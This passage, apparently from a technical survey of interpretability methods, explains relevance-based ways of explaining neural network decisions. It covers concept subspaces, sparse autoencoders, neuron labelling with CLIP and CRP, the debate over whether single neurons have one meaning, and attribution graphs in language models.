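| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| DSA, activations only | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
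| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Random subspaces improved the VGG16 score from 5.97 to 4.07, which is 60% of the gain of DRSA over an ordinary heatmap. DRSA should therefore be compared with other sets of four subspaces. Taking relevance into account improved the score from 3.20 to 2.81 on VGG16, and by a similar amount on a second copy of VGG16 with different weights. On NFNet there was no gain. The DRSA heatmaps for NFNet overlapped less than those from DSA, but removing the patches they highlighted did not lower the class score faster. Someone working with a modern classifier should run DSA as a control before attributing a good separation to the relevance scores.

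The test also favours features that occupy different places in the image. DRSA might separate the colour of a woodpecker's stripe from its shape, but this would do little to improve its patch-flipping score because both occupy the same pixels.

The most informative results came from closely related classes. Chormai and colleagues learned eight subspaces from 125 images of each of six kinds of butterfly, and linked each subspace to any species for which it was unusually relevant. Most subspaces were linked to only one species each, but one that seemed to detect white dots was relevant for both monarchs and admirals, and one that seemed to detect yellow surfaces was relevant for both ringlets and sulphurs. A similar analysis of the class "carton" isolated a watermark, which is discussed in a later section.

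### Concept activation vectors

PRCA and DRSA find directions that a person must then interpret, whereas a concept activation vector is built for a concept chosen in advance. To find a direction for stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to distinguish the two sets, and uses the linear classifier's weights as the direction. Chormai and colleagues describe the best-known method of this kind, TCAV, which scores a concept by the slope of the class score along its vector. This slope measures sensitivity, so it can be high even for a picture without stripes. Multiplying it by the activation along the vector gives a relevance.

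The classifier behind the vector is a linear probe, so the network need not use the direction it finds.

A further difficulty is that concept vectors are rarely at right angles. "Striped" and "zebra" have much in common, and the relevances of overlapping vectors do not simply add up. Chormai and colleagues therefore replace the second factor in the relevance formula:

$$R_k = (u_k^\top a)(u_k^{+} c)$$

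Here $u_k^{+}$ is a row of the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of concept vectors, which corrects for the overlap. The relevances of two concepts in the two-neuron layer then sum to 2 again, but each concept's relevance depends on the other concept. With $a = (3, 1)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, the concept $(1, 0)$ has zero relevance when the other concept is $(0, 1)$. When the other concept is $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ has a relevance of −6 and $(1, 1)$ has a relevance of 8.

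We could also treat the concepts as components that add up to the activations. The activations $(3, 1)$ are twice $(1, 0)$ plus once $(1, 1)$, and multiplying each component by $c$ gives 0 and 2 instead of −6 and 8. Both pairs sum to 2. The scores −6 and 8 come from multiplying how strongly each concept's detector responds by a corrected slope, while 0 and 2 measure how much of the logit comes from each part of the activations. A published concept relevance is hard to interpret unless the study also gives the full list of concepts and the formula.

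In the ResNet18 test, vectors trained on labelled concepts scored 2.57, compared with 2.40 for DSA and 2.16 for DRSA, again with error bars of up to 0.40. This test gives no evidence that labels make a direction more relevant, although they do make it easier to name.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds ingredients without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few of them for each input:

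$$a = b + \sum_k f_k d_k + e$$

The feature activation $f_k$ is how much of dictionary vector $d_k$ the autoencoder uses, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the error. Since $f_k$ is zero for most inputs, each feature may represent one recognisable thing. The relevance of feature $k$ is $f_k\, d_k^\top c$.

Some of the relevance also goes to the constant and the error. Even a small error can receive a large share, because an autoencoder trained to rebuild activations is not necessarily most accurate where the logit is most sensitive. If it rebuilds $(3, 1)$ as $(3, 0.5)$, the error is only 16% as long as the original vector. But the error is in the second neuron, so it receives half of the relevance, which no feature then explains. Reports of feature relevances should therefore include the error's relevance.

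Arora and colleagues list two further problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, one general feature becomes several narrow ones, and its relevance can be divided among them in amounts too small to notice. In absorption, a general feature does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific one activates instead. A feature labelled "dog" might then have no relevance for a photograph of a poodle.

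Their experiments compared autoencoder features with plain neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using the choice between verb forms described earlier. They used ready-made autoencoders with eight times as many features as the layer has activations, and counted the autoencoders' error as a unit. Most of the advantage that features had shown in earlier comparisons came from where researchers had measured the neurons. A feed-forward block mixes its neurons' activations before adding the result to the residual stream. Preserving the model's preference took about 100 times fewer units when the neurons were scored before this mixing than when the outputs were scored after it. Switching from integrated gradients to an LRP-derived score closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

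The large difference likely arises because each neuron applies its own non-linear function, which gives its axis a special role in the computation. Interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The mixed outputs have no such function, so their axes are arbitrary. Arora and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Their sentences came from simple templates, but they found similar results in two Gemma models.

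### Whether single neurons have one meaning

Researchers began looking for better units than neurons after observing that many neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that this makes the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, and gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores them in overlapping directions. If superposition is common, the relevance of a single neuron explains little about why a classifier gave its answer.

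In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons in a famous Inception v1 circuit. The circuit had appeared to spread a car feature over these unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the classifier's last layers to a fault in its architecture. After later architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but they did not pack unrelated things together.

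Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many poles that seemed to mix meanings had developed step by step from one meaning. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job.

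*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this claim in another Qwen model. The researchers wrote descriptions of the model's neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits that produce them, and found that most neurons have one dominant role but some have a mix of roles.

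*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and questions about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

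The words "at once" make this claim narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still have one role for one input and a different role for another. The narrower claim is nearly enough for explaining a single answer, since relevance is also specific to an input. If a neuron detects cats in one photograph and cars in the next, its relevance has a clear meaning in each case. Problems arise when a researcher averages the relevance over a data set or gives the neuron one name.

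The objections so far concern a related property, how few neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert blocks (small feed-forward blocks, of which each token uses only a few), and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. A list of relevant neurons can therefore be far too long to read even if every neuron on it has one meaning. The reply did not test the 90% estimate.

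The two sides may also be describing different parts of a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among feed-forward neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. The argument is theoretical, with support from small models, and it fits the results of Arora and colleagues, who found that neurons worked well as units only before their outputs were mixed.

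For image classifiers, the new evidence makes channels a better starting point than they seemed in 2023, at least in recent architectures. The evidence is weaker for interpreting the deepest channels of the original Inception v1, which Cammarata still finds messy after retraining. Directions are still useful, because the best single channel in VGG16 carried less than a tenth of the layer's relevance for a class, so a readable explanation has to group channels somehow, whatever each one means. If a researcher already has labelled examples of the concept, training on them is usually worthwhile. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

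### Which layer to score

The first consideration in choosing a layer is what kind of feature the classifier's answer might depend on. Chormai and colleagues matched VGG16's channels to labelled visual concepts. In the last layer of the fourth convolutional block, channels matched 51 concepts well enough to count, including 22 textures, 15 parts of objects and 10 whole objects. In the last layer of the fifth block, they matched 96, including 31 objects and 11 kinds of scene. A question about the pattern on a butterfly's wing therefore calls for an earlier layer than a question about whether the background affected the answer. The butterfly analysis used NFNet's first stage, and the main tests on NFNet used the second.

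Single neurons and channels are best scored right after their non-linear function. In a transformer's residual stream, where the axes have no special role, directions or autoencoder features are safer to score.

Scores for a layer's units omit any relevance that passes through a skip connection around them, so it can be better to score the layer where the two paths rejoin. Xiong and colleagues instead copy the bypassing values into the layer as extra units, so that these values also receive relevance. They also fix each layer's total relevance at 1, which helps when comparing scores across layers, unless positive and negative relevance nearly cancel and the original total is close to zero.

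The analysis is worth repeating in a neighbouring layer and with a different number of subspaces. Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with DSA, its control, in three layers of VGG16 and with 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces, and DRSA did better in most cases. That result supports DRSA over DSA but does not identify a correct number of subspaces. If there are too few, the ball and the players' faces share a heatmap, and if there are too many, a person has to inspect as many as sixteen heatmaps for every image.

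## Finding out what a relevant unit detects

When VGG-16 classifies a photograph as a dog, channel 274 in one of its later convolutional layers can be among the most relevant. Its relevance score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the channel responds to. To find out, Achtibat and colleagues use concept relevance propagation (CRP) to locate where in the photograph the channel's relevance comes from. They then use relevance maximisation to collect other images for which the same channel was highly relevant. For channel 274 and the class "dog", these images show fur.

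### One heatmap per channel

CRP is LRP with a mask:

1. Choose an output, such as the logit for "dog", and propagate its relevance down to the hidden layer.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions and rank the channels.
3. Choose one channel and set the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero.
4. Continue the propagation down to the pixels.

The mask adds one factor to the formula for LRP's messages:

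$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In layers without a chosen channel, every $m_j$ is 1. The result is a conditional heatmap, which shows the pixels that affected the class through this channel.

The three-unit network from the section on LRP has three conditional heatmaps, which are the rows of messages from each hidden unit to the two inputs: (2, 4) for $h_1$, (−2, 1) for $h_2$ and (3, −6) for $h_3$. They add up to the ordinary heatmap, (3, −1). The entries of each conditional heatmap sum to its unit's relevance, which is 6 for $h_1$, −1 for $h_2$ and −3 for $h_3$. In larger networks, the entries sum to the unit's relevance only if the layers below conserve relevance.

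Heatmap colours show relevance per pixel, so it helps to read each channel's summed relevance alongside the pictures. Suppose a fur channel gives 0.001 to each of 3,000 pixels and an eye channel gives 0.02 to each of 50. The eye looks 20 times as strong, but the fur has three times the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues found this pattern in a photograph of a dog. The eye stood out in the ordinary heatmap, although fur contributed more to the answer.

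Choosing two channels in the same layer adds their heatmaps together. Choosing channels in two different layers keeps only the relevance that passed through both. Stopping the backward pass one layer below a chosen channel shows which lower channels contributed to it. A user can also add up each channel's relevance within each region of the image and colour the region by its most relevant channel, which produces a map called a concept atlas. Each conditional heatmap needs its own backward pass, so in practice people inspect only the top few channels.

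### Choosing example images by relevance

A conditional heatmap still marks only a place. To see what a channel responds to there, people usually look at the images in a data set that activate it most, a method known as activation maximisation. Relevance maximisation ranks the images by the channel's relevance $R_p$ at each position $p$ instead, using either the sum or the highest value:

$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_p R_p(x), \qquad T_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_p R_p(x)$$

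The two rankings differ when the next layer ignores a strong activation. Suppose a neuron computes $y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$ and the logit is $y$:

| Image | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Logit | Relevance of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Activation maximisation picks image A to illustrate unit $x_1$, although the unit has no effect on the logit for that image. Relevance maximisation picks image B. In a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues compared the average activation and relevance of the neurons in one channel and found a correlation of only 0.111. For a single, strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547.

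The images that activate a channel most can differ widely from those for which it is most relevant. One VGG-16 channel activates most on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but it is most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile, which suggests that it detects grey, coarsely patterned surfaces. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top alligator image, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance, but ranked 27th, with 0.8%, for the ambulance image that activated it most. Another channel activates most on whiskers and spider webs but is most relevant for written characters, including watermarks.

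These cases show that the two methods disagree, but not which one is right. The first layer of a bird classifier is a better test, because its weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Channels 38 and 55 both activate most strongly on green images, but the relevance-based examples for channel 55 show yellow. Both have large positive weights for green, but red strongly suppresses channel 38 and blue suppresses channel 55. Yellow combines red and green without blue, so the weights support the relevance-based reading.

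The choice between sum and maximum also matters. For a channel most relevant to coral reefs, scuba divers and sea snakes, ranking images by highest activation returned mostly long-furred dog legs. Ranking them by summed activation, or by either measure of relevance, returned maritime scenes.

Relevance-based examples are biased too. Examples chosen for "dog" will mostly be dogs, whatever the channel detects, so they cannot show whether it detects fur or another feature that dogs share. Examples for several classes are more informative. If propagation starts from the logit, the ranking also favours images with high logits, because they have more relevance to divide. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both activation-based and relevance-based examples, because activation shows what a channel can respond to and relevance shows when the network uses it.

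### The woodpecker and the buttons

The ordinary heatmap of the Northern Flicker did not show whether the colour or the shape of the red stripe on its head mattered. The conditional heatmap for one of the most relevant channels highlighted the head, and the channel's example images, masked to show only the relevant parts, were all red. This suggests that colour mattered, though recolouring the stripe in the photograph would be a more direct test. A second channel's heatmap highlighted the eye, and its examples were black and brown eyes, including those of cats and dogs. Two channels detected the dotted texture on the torso, and another detected stripes and elongated dots on the wings. The concept atlas also showed red as the second most relevant feature in the tail, where the bird has another, less obvious red stripe.

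Achtibat and colleagues found the four button channels in VGG-16 by searching for duplicates. They compared the channels' activation maps on one another's example images using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two channels are active at the same positions in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active at the same position. The four fell into one cluster, whose examples included keyboard keys, telephone dials and roof shingles. Only the conditional heatmaps showed that the round-button channels count for "remote control" and against "laptop", while the keyboard channel does the opposite. Merging the four into one "button" unit would let their positive and negative relevance cancel, so the unit might look unimportant for both classes.

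### Whether people understand the result

The user study with the black border, described at the start, tested these explanations on people with no particular background in AI. Achtibat and colleagues recruited 25 participants per method through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each participant only one kind of explanation. Averaged over the cases with and without an influence, participants were right 81% of the time with CRP, while the four heatmap methods ranged from 52% (integrated gradients) to 64% (Grad-CAM).

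Yet participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, perhaps because it gave them more to look at. The detailed heatmaps of LRP and integrated gradients were rated the clearest, although people shown integrated gradients were still guessing. Self-reported confidence was no better a guide to which method worked, at about 76% for CRP and 77% for integrated gradients. A developer who chose the explanation method that users found clearest could easily choose one that doesn't work.

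### Heatmaps from intermediate layers

Grad-CAM stops at a hidden layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It multiplies each channel's activation map $A_k$ by a weight, adds up the maps and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

$$L = \sum_k \alpha_k A_k$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average slope of the class score over the positions in the map. This works well in the last convolutional layer. In earlier layers, the slopes become noisy and the weights more even, so Grad-CAM cannot identify the important channels.

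In *Relevance-CAM* (2021), Lee, Kim and colleagues replaced the gradient with the channel's total relevance from LRP. They tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the highest-scoring half of the pixels and measuring the percentage fall in the class's probability, where a smaller fall is better. Score-CAM is another version that avoids gradients.

| Method | ResNet-50, middle layer | ResNet-50, last layer | VGG-16, middle layer | VGG-16, last layer |
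|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 23.1 | 85.4 | 23.2 |
| Score-CAM | 56.6 | 21.9 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.0 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 22.4 |

The methods perform similarly in the last layer. Relevance helps a lot in the middle layers of ResNet-50 but less in those of VGG-16, where a fall of 72% means the map misses most of what the classifier needs. Lee and colleagues conclude that VGG-16's middle layers extract fewer class-specific features.

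The values in these maps are not shares of the logit, because a channel's relevance already depends on its activation and Relevance-CAM multiplies by the activation again. Relevance-CAM also starts the propagation with the full logit for the chosen class and a small negative amount for every other class, so that the starting relevances sum to zero. This makes the map more specific to the class but gives up conservation. Because the map merges all the channels, it is better for finding a layer worth investigating than for finding out what one channel detects. The channel weights are useful for the latter. For a photograph of a tench, the three channels with the highest relevance weights in a middle layer were active on the fish, while the channels that Grad-CAM ranked highest were not.

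### Searching and labelling thousands of units

Inception-v3 has 17,216 channels, too many for a person to inspect one by one. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated the work with CLIP, a type of model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. For each unit, SemanticLens takes the images that activate it most, usually 30, and uses CRP to crop away the parts that did not contribute. It then averages the cropped images' embeddings to get one embedding for the unit. A user can type "watermark" and retrieve the units whose embeddings are closest to that of the word. To label a unit automatically, SemanticLens picks the closest entry from a list of labels, or leaves the unit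 unlabelled if an empty text matches just as well. CRP's relevance scores then show which of the labelled units a given answer depended on.

Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "person" and found one neuron that detects hijabs and another that detects dark skin. The dark-skin neuron was relevant for the class "steel drum", which may be a fairness problem and which inspecting neurons at random would be unlikely to reveal. They found no neuron that matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, although the network has a class for oxen.

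SemanticLens chooses its example images by activation, so a label describes what excites a unit, even when the network uses the unit for something else. A more common error comes from things that occur together. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that detects cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so the images suggest the label "cat". Their remedy is to pair each highly activating image with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average, such as a cat without a carton. If $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the two embeddings, both of length 1, the method uses

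$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

to remove what the images have in common. The product in angle brackets measures their similarity, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract, from 0 for nothing to 1 for all of it.

Each label was tested by having an image generator draw it and measuring the neuron's average activation on the generated images, as a percentage of its maximum. The table gives the results for 200 channels of ResNet-50. The first column uses a fixed list of class names. The other columns add labels that a vision-language model wrote after seeing either the activating images alone or both sets of images. Linear Explanations, an older method, describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". CLIP-Dissect is also an older method and is based on CLIP.

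| Method | Fixed list | Plus labels from activating images | Plus labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| Contrastive, $\gamma = 1$ | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |

Better candidate labels helped SemanticLens about as much as the new method did. The test also gives higher scores to labels that describe a unit's strongest activations. When Bouanani and colleagues instead correlated the labels with activations across ordinary photographs, Linear Explanations did best.

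Subtracting too much creates new errors. One neuron responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals in similar landscapes. The subtraction removed "animal", and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With weaker subtraction ($\gamma = 0.5$), it chose "African elephant". In a skin cancer model, the two sets of images were so alike that full subtraction did worse than SemanticLens on the fixed list. Its correlation was 12%, compared with 18% for SemanticLens.

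*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for labels without a fixed list. A language model proposes a label, and LINE generates five images of it, measures the neuron's activation and returns the result to the language model for another attempt. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general label to cover the best ones. For one neuron, the first label was "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated it more. On average, 25% of the final labels were missing from standard lists. In ResNet-50, the activations separated generated images of LINE's label from other images with a score of 0.97, against 0.88 for the best older method (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). However, this test rewards labels whose generated images activate the neuron, which is also what LINE searches for. On real photographs, its labels correlated less well with activation than those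 of an older captioning method in both networks trained to recognise scenes.

### Where names go wrong

Whole example images can mislead even experts, and Achtibat and colleagues admit that this happened to them. In the images for one channel, a bright red spot on a bird's head and a blue spark from a drill draw the eye. The researchers cropped each image to the part that could affect the most active neuron, then hid every pixel whose relevance for the channel was below 40% of the maximum. This left the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like trails of the sparks. The researchers still describe naming a unit as subjective.

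A label can also be wrong even if it fits all the images that activate a channel most. Suppose a channel responds only to dogs and someone names it "animal". A person who checks the label against the channel's top images will approve it, because they all show animals, even though the channel doesn't respond to most animals. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier human studies checked labels in this way. It instead estimates the correlation between a label and the neuron's activation over a whole data set.

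This requires people to judge images that mostly don't show the feature, so even a small error rate can produce more false marks than correct ones. Raters on Mechanical Turk made mistakes on 13% of images, even for plain labels such as "lizard". If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, a rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by showing raters the most informative images and combining several ratings with a prior estimate from an image-text model. In their comparison, Linear Explanations produced the best labels, ahead of newer methods based on language models. The study came before LINE and the contrastive method, so it doesn't include them.

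Some units have no good single name. *DUNE* (2026) describes a language-model neuron automatically labelled "mathematical limits and infinity". The passages that activate it include a formula with a limit, the name of a chicken restaurant and a sentence about the federal no-fly list. For images, Dreyer and colleagues measure a unit's clarity, or how alike its examples are, by the average similarity of their embeddings. Their measures of clarity, similarity and multiple meanings all correlated above 0.74 with the judgements of Mechanical Turk participants. A unit with high clarity can still get the wrong name. For example, a carton neuron whose examples all show cats in cartons would have high clarity but could still be labelled "cat".

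A better test is whether the name predicts what the classifier will do with new images. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to match several neurons relevant for the class "ox" to palm trees, carts and Indian people. They then generated pictures of these things without an ox. For pictures containing only one of them, the "ox" logits were easy to tell apart from those of real ox photographs, with a separation score above 0.98. For pictures containing all three, the score fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers more than half the time.

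## Tracing relevance from one layer to the next

Example images may show that one channel detects feathers and another detects branches, but not how the network combines them. LRP computes this as it propagates relevance down through the layers. Each neuron passes its relevance to the layer below as separate messages, $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, which LRP normally adds up and discards. Keeping the messages gives a graph whose nodes are the units and whose edges carry the relevance passed between them.

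Some papers instead define an edge as how much one unit raised another unit's activation, regardless of the final output. In the network with three hidden units, the input $(1, 2)$ gave $h_2$ an activation of 1, to which $x_1$ contributed 2 and $x_2$ contributed −1. The edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ is +2 if it explains $h_2$, but −2 if it explains the logit, because $h_2$ counts against the class. Readers have to check whether a positive edge means that a unit activates the next unit or that it supports the class.

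### Relevance moving between words

Schwarzenberg and colleagues drew such a graph for text in 2019. Their classifier starts from a grammatical parse, which links each word to related words in the sentence. Every hidden layer keeps one list of activations per word and mixes it with those of the linked words, so they could display hidden relevance on the sentence. They trained a network with two such layers on 20,000 PubMed abstracts to label sentences as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. The network reached an F1 score of 0.822, where 1 is perfect.

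The network correctly labelled "A total of 116 patients were randomized" as a result. These are the main words' shares of the relevance, in per cent:

| Word | Input | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| 116 | 26 | 18 | 41 |
| patients | 19 | 21 | 0 |
| were | 22 | 18 | 30 |
| randomized | 19 | 27 | 3 |

The edges show that "patients" has no relevance after the second layer because its information moved to the position of "116", along with information from "total". Similarly, most of the relevance of "randomized" moved to "were". A heatmap of the input words would show four words with similar scores, but not these combinations.

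To test the edges, the researchers summed each edge's relevance over the layers and deleted edges from the parse. F1 fell much faster when they deleted the most relevant edges first than when they started with the least relevant. With nearly all the edges gone, F1 was still around 0.78, so most of the evidence was in the words themselves. The graph can't show a word counting against a label, because the researchers used the positive-only rule and kept the last layer's weights non-negative.

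### From feathers and wood to an animal on a branch

Graphs of the hidden channels in an image classifier need example images at every node, because the channels do not correspond to words. Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a bee-eater, a colourful bird. They started from a late-layer channel, number 102, which they named "animal on branch". Using CRP, they kept only the relevance that passed through this channel and used it to rank the channels one layer down. They then repeated the step for the two highest-ranked channels. The resulting concept composition graph leads from "animal on branch" to channels they called "wood (horizontal)", "brown, knobby", "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads".

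The graph suggests that the channel responds to animal texture combined with horizontal structure, which is more specific than the channel's name implies. The graph also depends on the photograph, since the example images indicate that fur can replace feathers. Because the researchers drew only two lower channels per node, many weaker ones could have mattered more in total without appearing in the graph.

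A classifier of 3D shapes takes a list of points in space as input, which offers another way to display its hidden layers. PointNet++, a common design, repeatedly selects centre points, groups each with its neighbours, applies a convolution to each group and keeps the highest activations. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Hidden Semantics in the Intermediate Layers of 3D Point Cloud Classification*, passed relevance back through these steps and displayed each layer's relevance on the original points. In early layers of PointNet++, relevance was scattered or covered flat surfaces, such as a table top. In deeper layers, it concentrated on parts such as chair seats and table legs. In two other networks, PointNet and PointConv, relevance fell on similar parts in every layer and only became more concentrated with depth.

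Object parts identified from these maps overlapped with human-labelled parts by 71.3% on average, although the networks had learned only from labels for whole objects. This is good evidence that the maps follow real parts, but not that the relevance values are accurate. The grouping step is a particular concern because it subtracts the centre's value from each neighbour's, and the propagation rule then divides by the difference. If the neighbour's value is 0.50 and the centre's is 0.49, the neighbour receives 50 times the relevance being distributed and the centre receives −49 times. The published rule has no constant to limit this, as the epsilon rule does.

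### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

The edges below a neuron can show that it has more than one role. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for both a dog and a maze, and two lower units contribute $(5, 0)$ for the dog and $(0, 5)$ for the maze. The activation is the same in both cases, but a different lower unit produces it.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split neurons:

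1. Collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, divide the neuron's activation among the units one layer down, using gradient times activation.
3. Sort the resulting lists of contributions into clusters. The average list of each cluster defines a "virtual neuron".
4. Assign any new image to the virtual neuron with the closest list.

In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, clustering by contributions separated lipsticks from boars in one neuron and printed letters from orcas in another. To judge the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured how similar the crops' CLIP embeddings were. In three sizes of ResNet, clustering by contributions produced more coherent groups than clustering by the layer's activations. Activations reflect everything in the picture, including objects that don't matter to the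 neuron. For a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon, they differ between a picture with a boat and one with an aeroplane.

The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the method will split a neuron with a single role as readily as one with several. Only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons seemed to benefit much from splitting. CLIP can also miss similarities. One neuron appeared to detect triangular shapes, including dog ears and the sails of toy windmills, but CLIP treated these as unrelated. The virtual neurons also do not have separate effects, because they all share the original neuron's outgoing weights.

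In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models. They group texts by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to a feature, using a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. They also sample texts from the feature's whole range of activation so that they don't miss its weaker uses.

### Attribution graphs in language models

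The most detailed graphs of this kind come from language models, which work like classifiers with one class for every possible next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network that reproduces the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from a large set of features, few of which are active for any token. They then fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for one prompt, as conservative propagation does. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

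$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edges entering a feature add up to its input before the non-linear function. They explain the next feature's activation, not the final logit.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths to "basketball". One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other led from the name to features for basketball, which also lowered the logit for "football". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either path, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot but the other path changed much less, as expected from the graph.

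To measure the influence of one feature on another through intermediate steps, they take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges entering each node to sum to 1, and add up all paths:

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, and each higher power adds paths one step longer. Because of the absolute values, $B$ measures the strength of an influence but not its direction. The rank correlation of $B$ with the effects of ablating features was 0.72. The graphs were less reliable over long distances, so a direct link deserves more trust than a chain through ten layers. One layer after a change to the activations, its effects in the transcoder-based version and in the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

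Fixing the attention weights can also remove the most interesting step from the explanation. One model correctly answered "B" to a question with three options about the year World War II ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that information had affected the answer by directing attention to option B.

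In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) address this by dividing each head's relevance equally among queries, keys and values. Their method, UNPACK, builds a graph of attention heads and feed-forward blocks from one forward pass, without gradients or training. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had used interventions to learn how the model chooses between two names. For example, after "Alice and Bob went shopping, and Bob handed a drink to", the next word should be "Alice". For each of three known connections, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95% of cases, typically among the top three.

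In other models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between UNPACK's scores and ablation effects ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 within each layer. This test added up all of a component's outgoing edges before cutting them, so it provides little evidence about any single edge.

Chen and colleagues also found that components in the first layer received high scores on every prompt. When they removed the name-choosing task from the prompt, the known components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in the first layer appeared about as often as before. The first layer's scores were therefore largely independent of the task. One cannot see this from a graph of a single input, so it helps to draw a second graph for a similar input that lacks the feature of interest.

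Researchers have begun to use attribution graphs beyond text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to an image generator and checks individual influences by ablating one source at a time in the original model. It reports fidelity similar to that of graphs for language models, though all 86 features it tested came from its own case studies.

### Relevance patching

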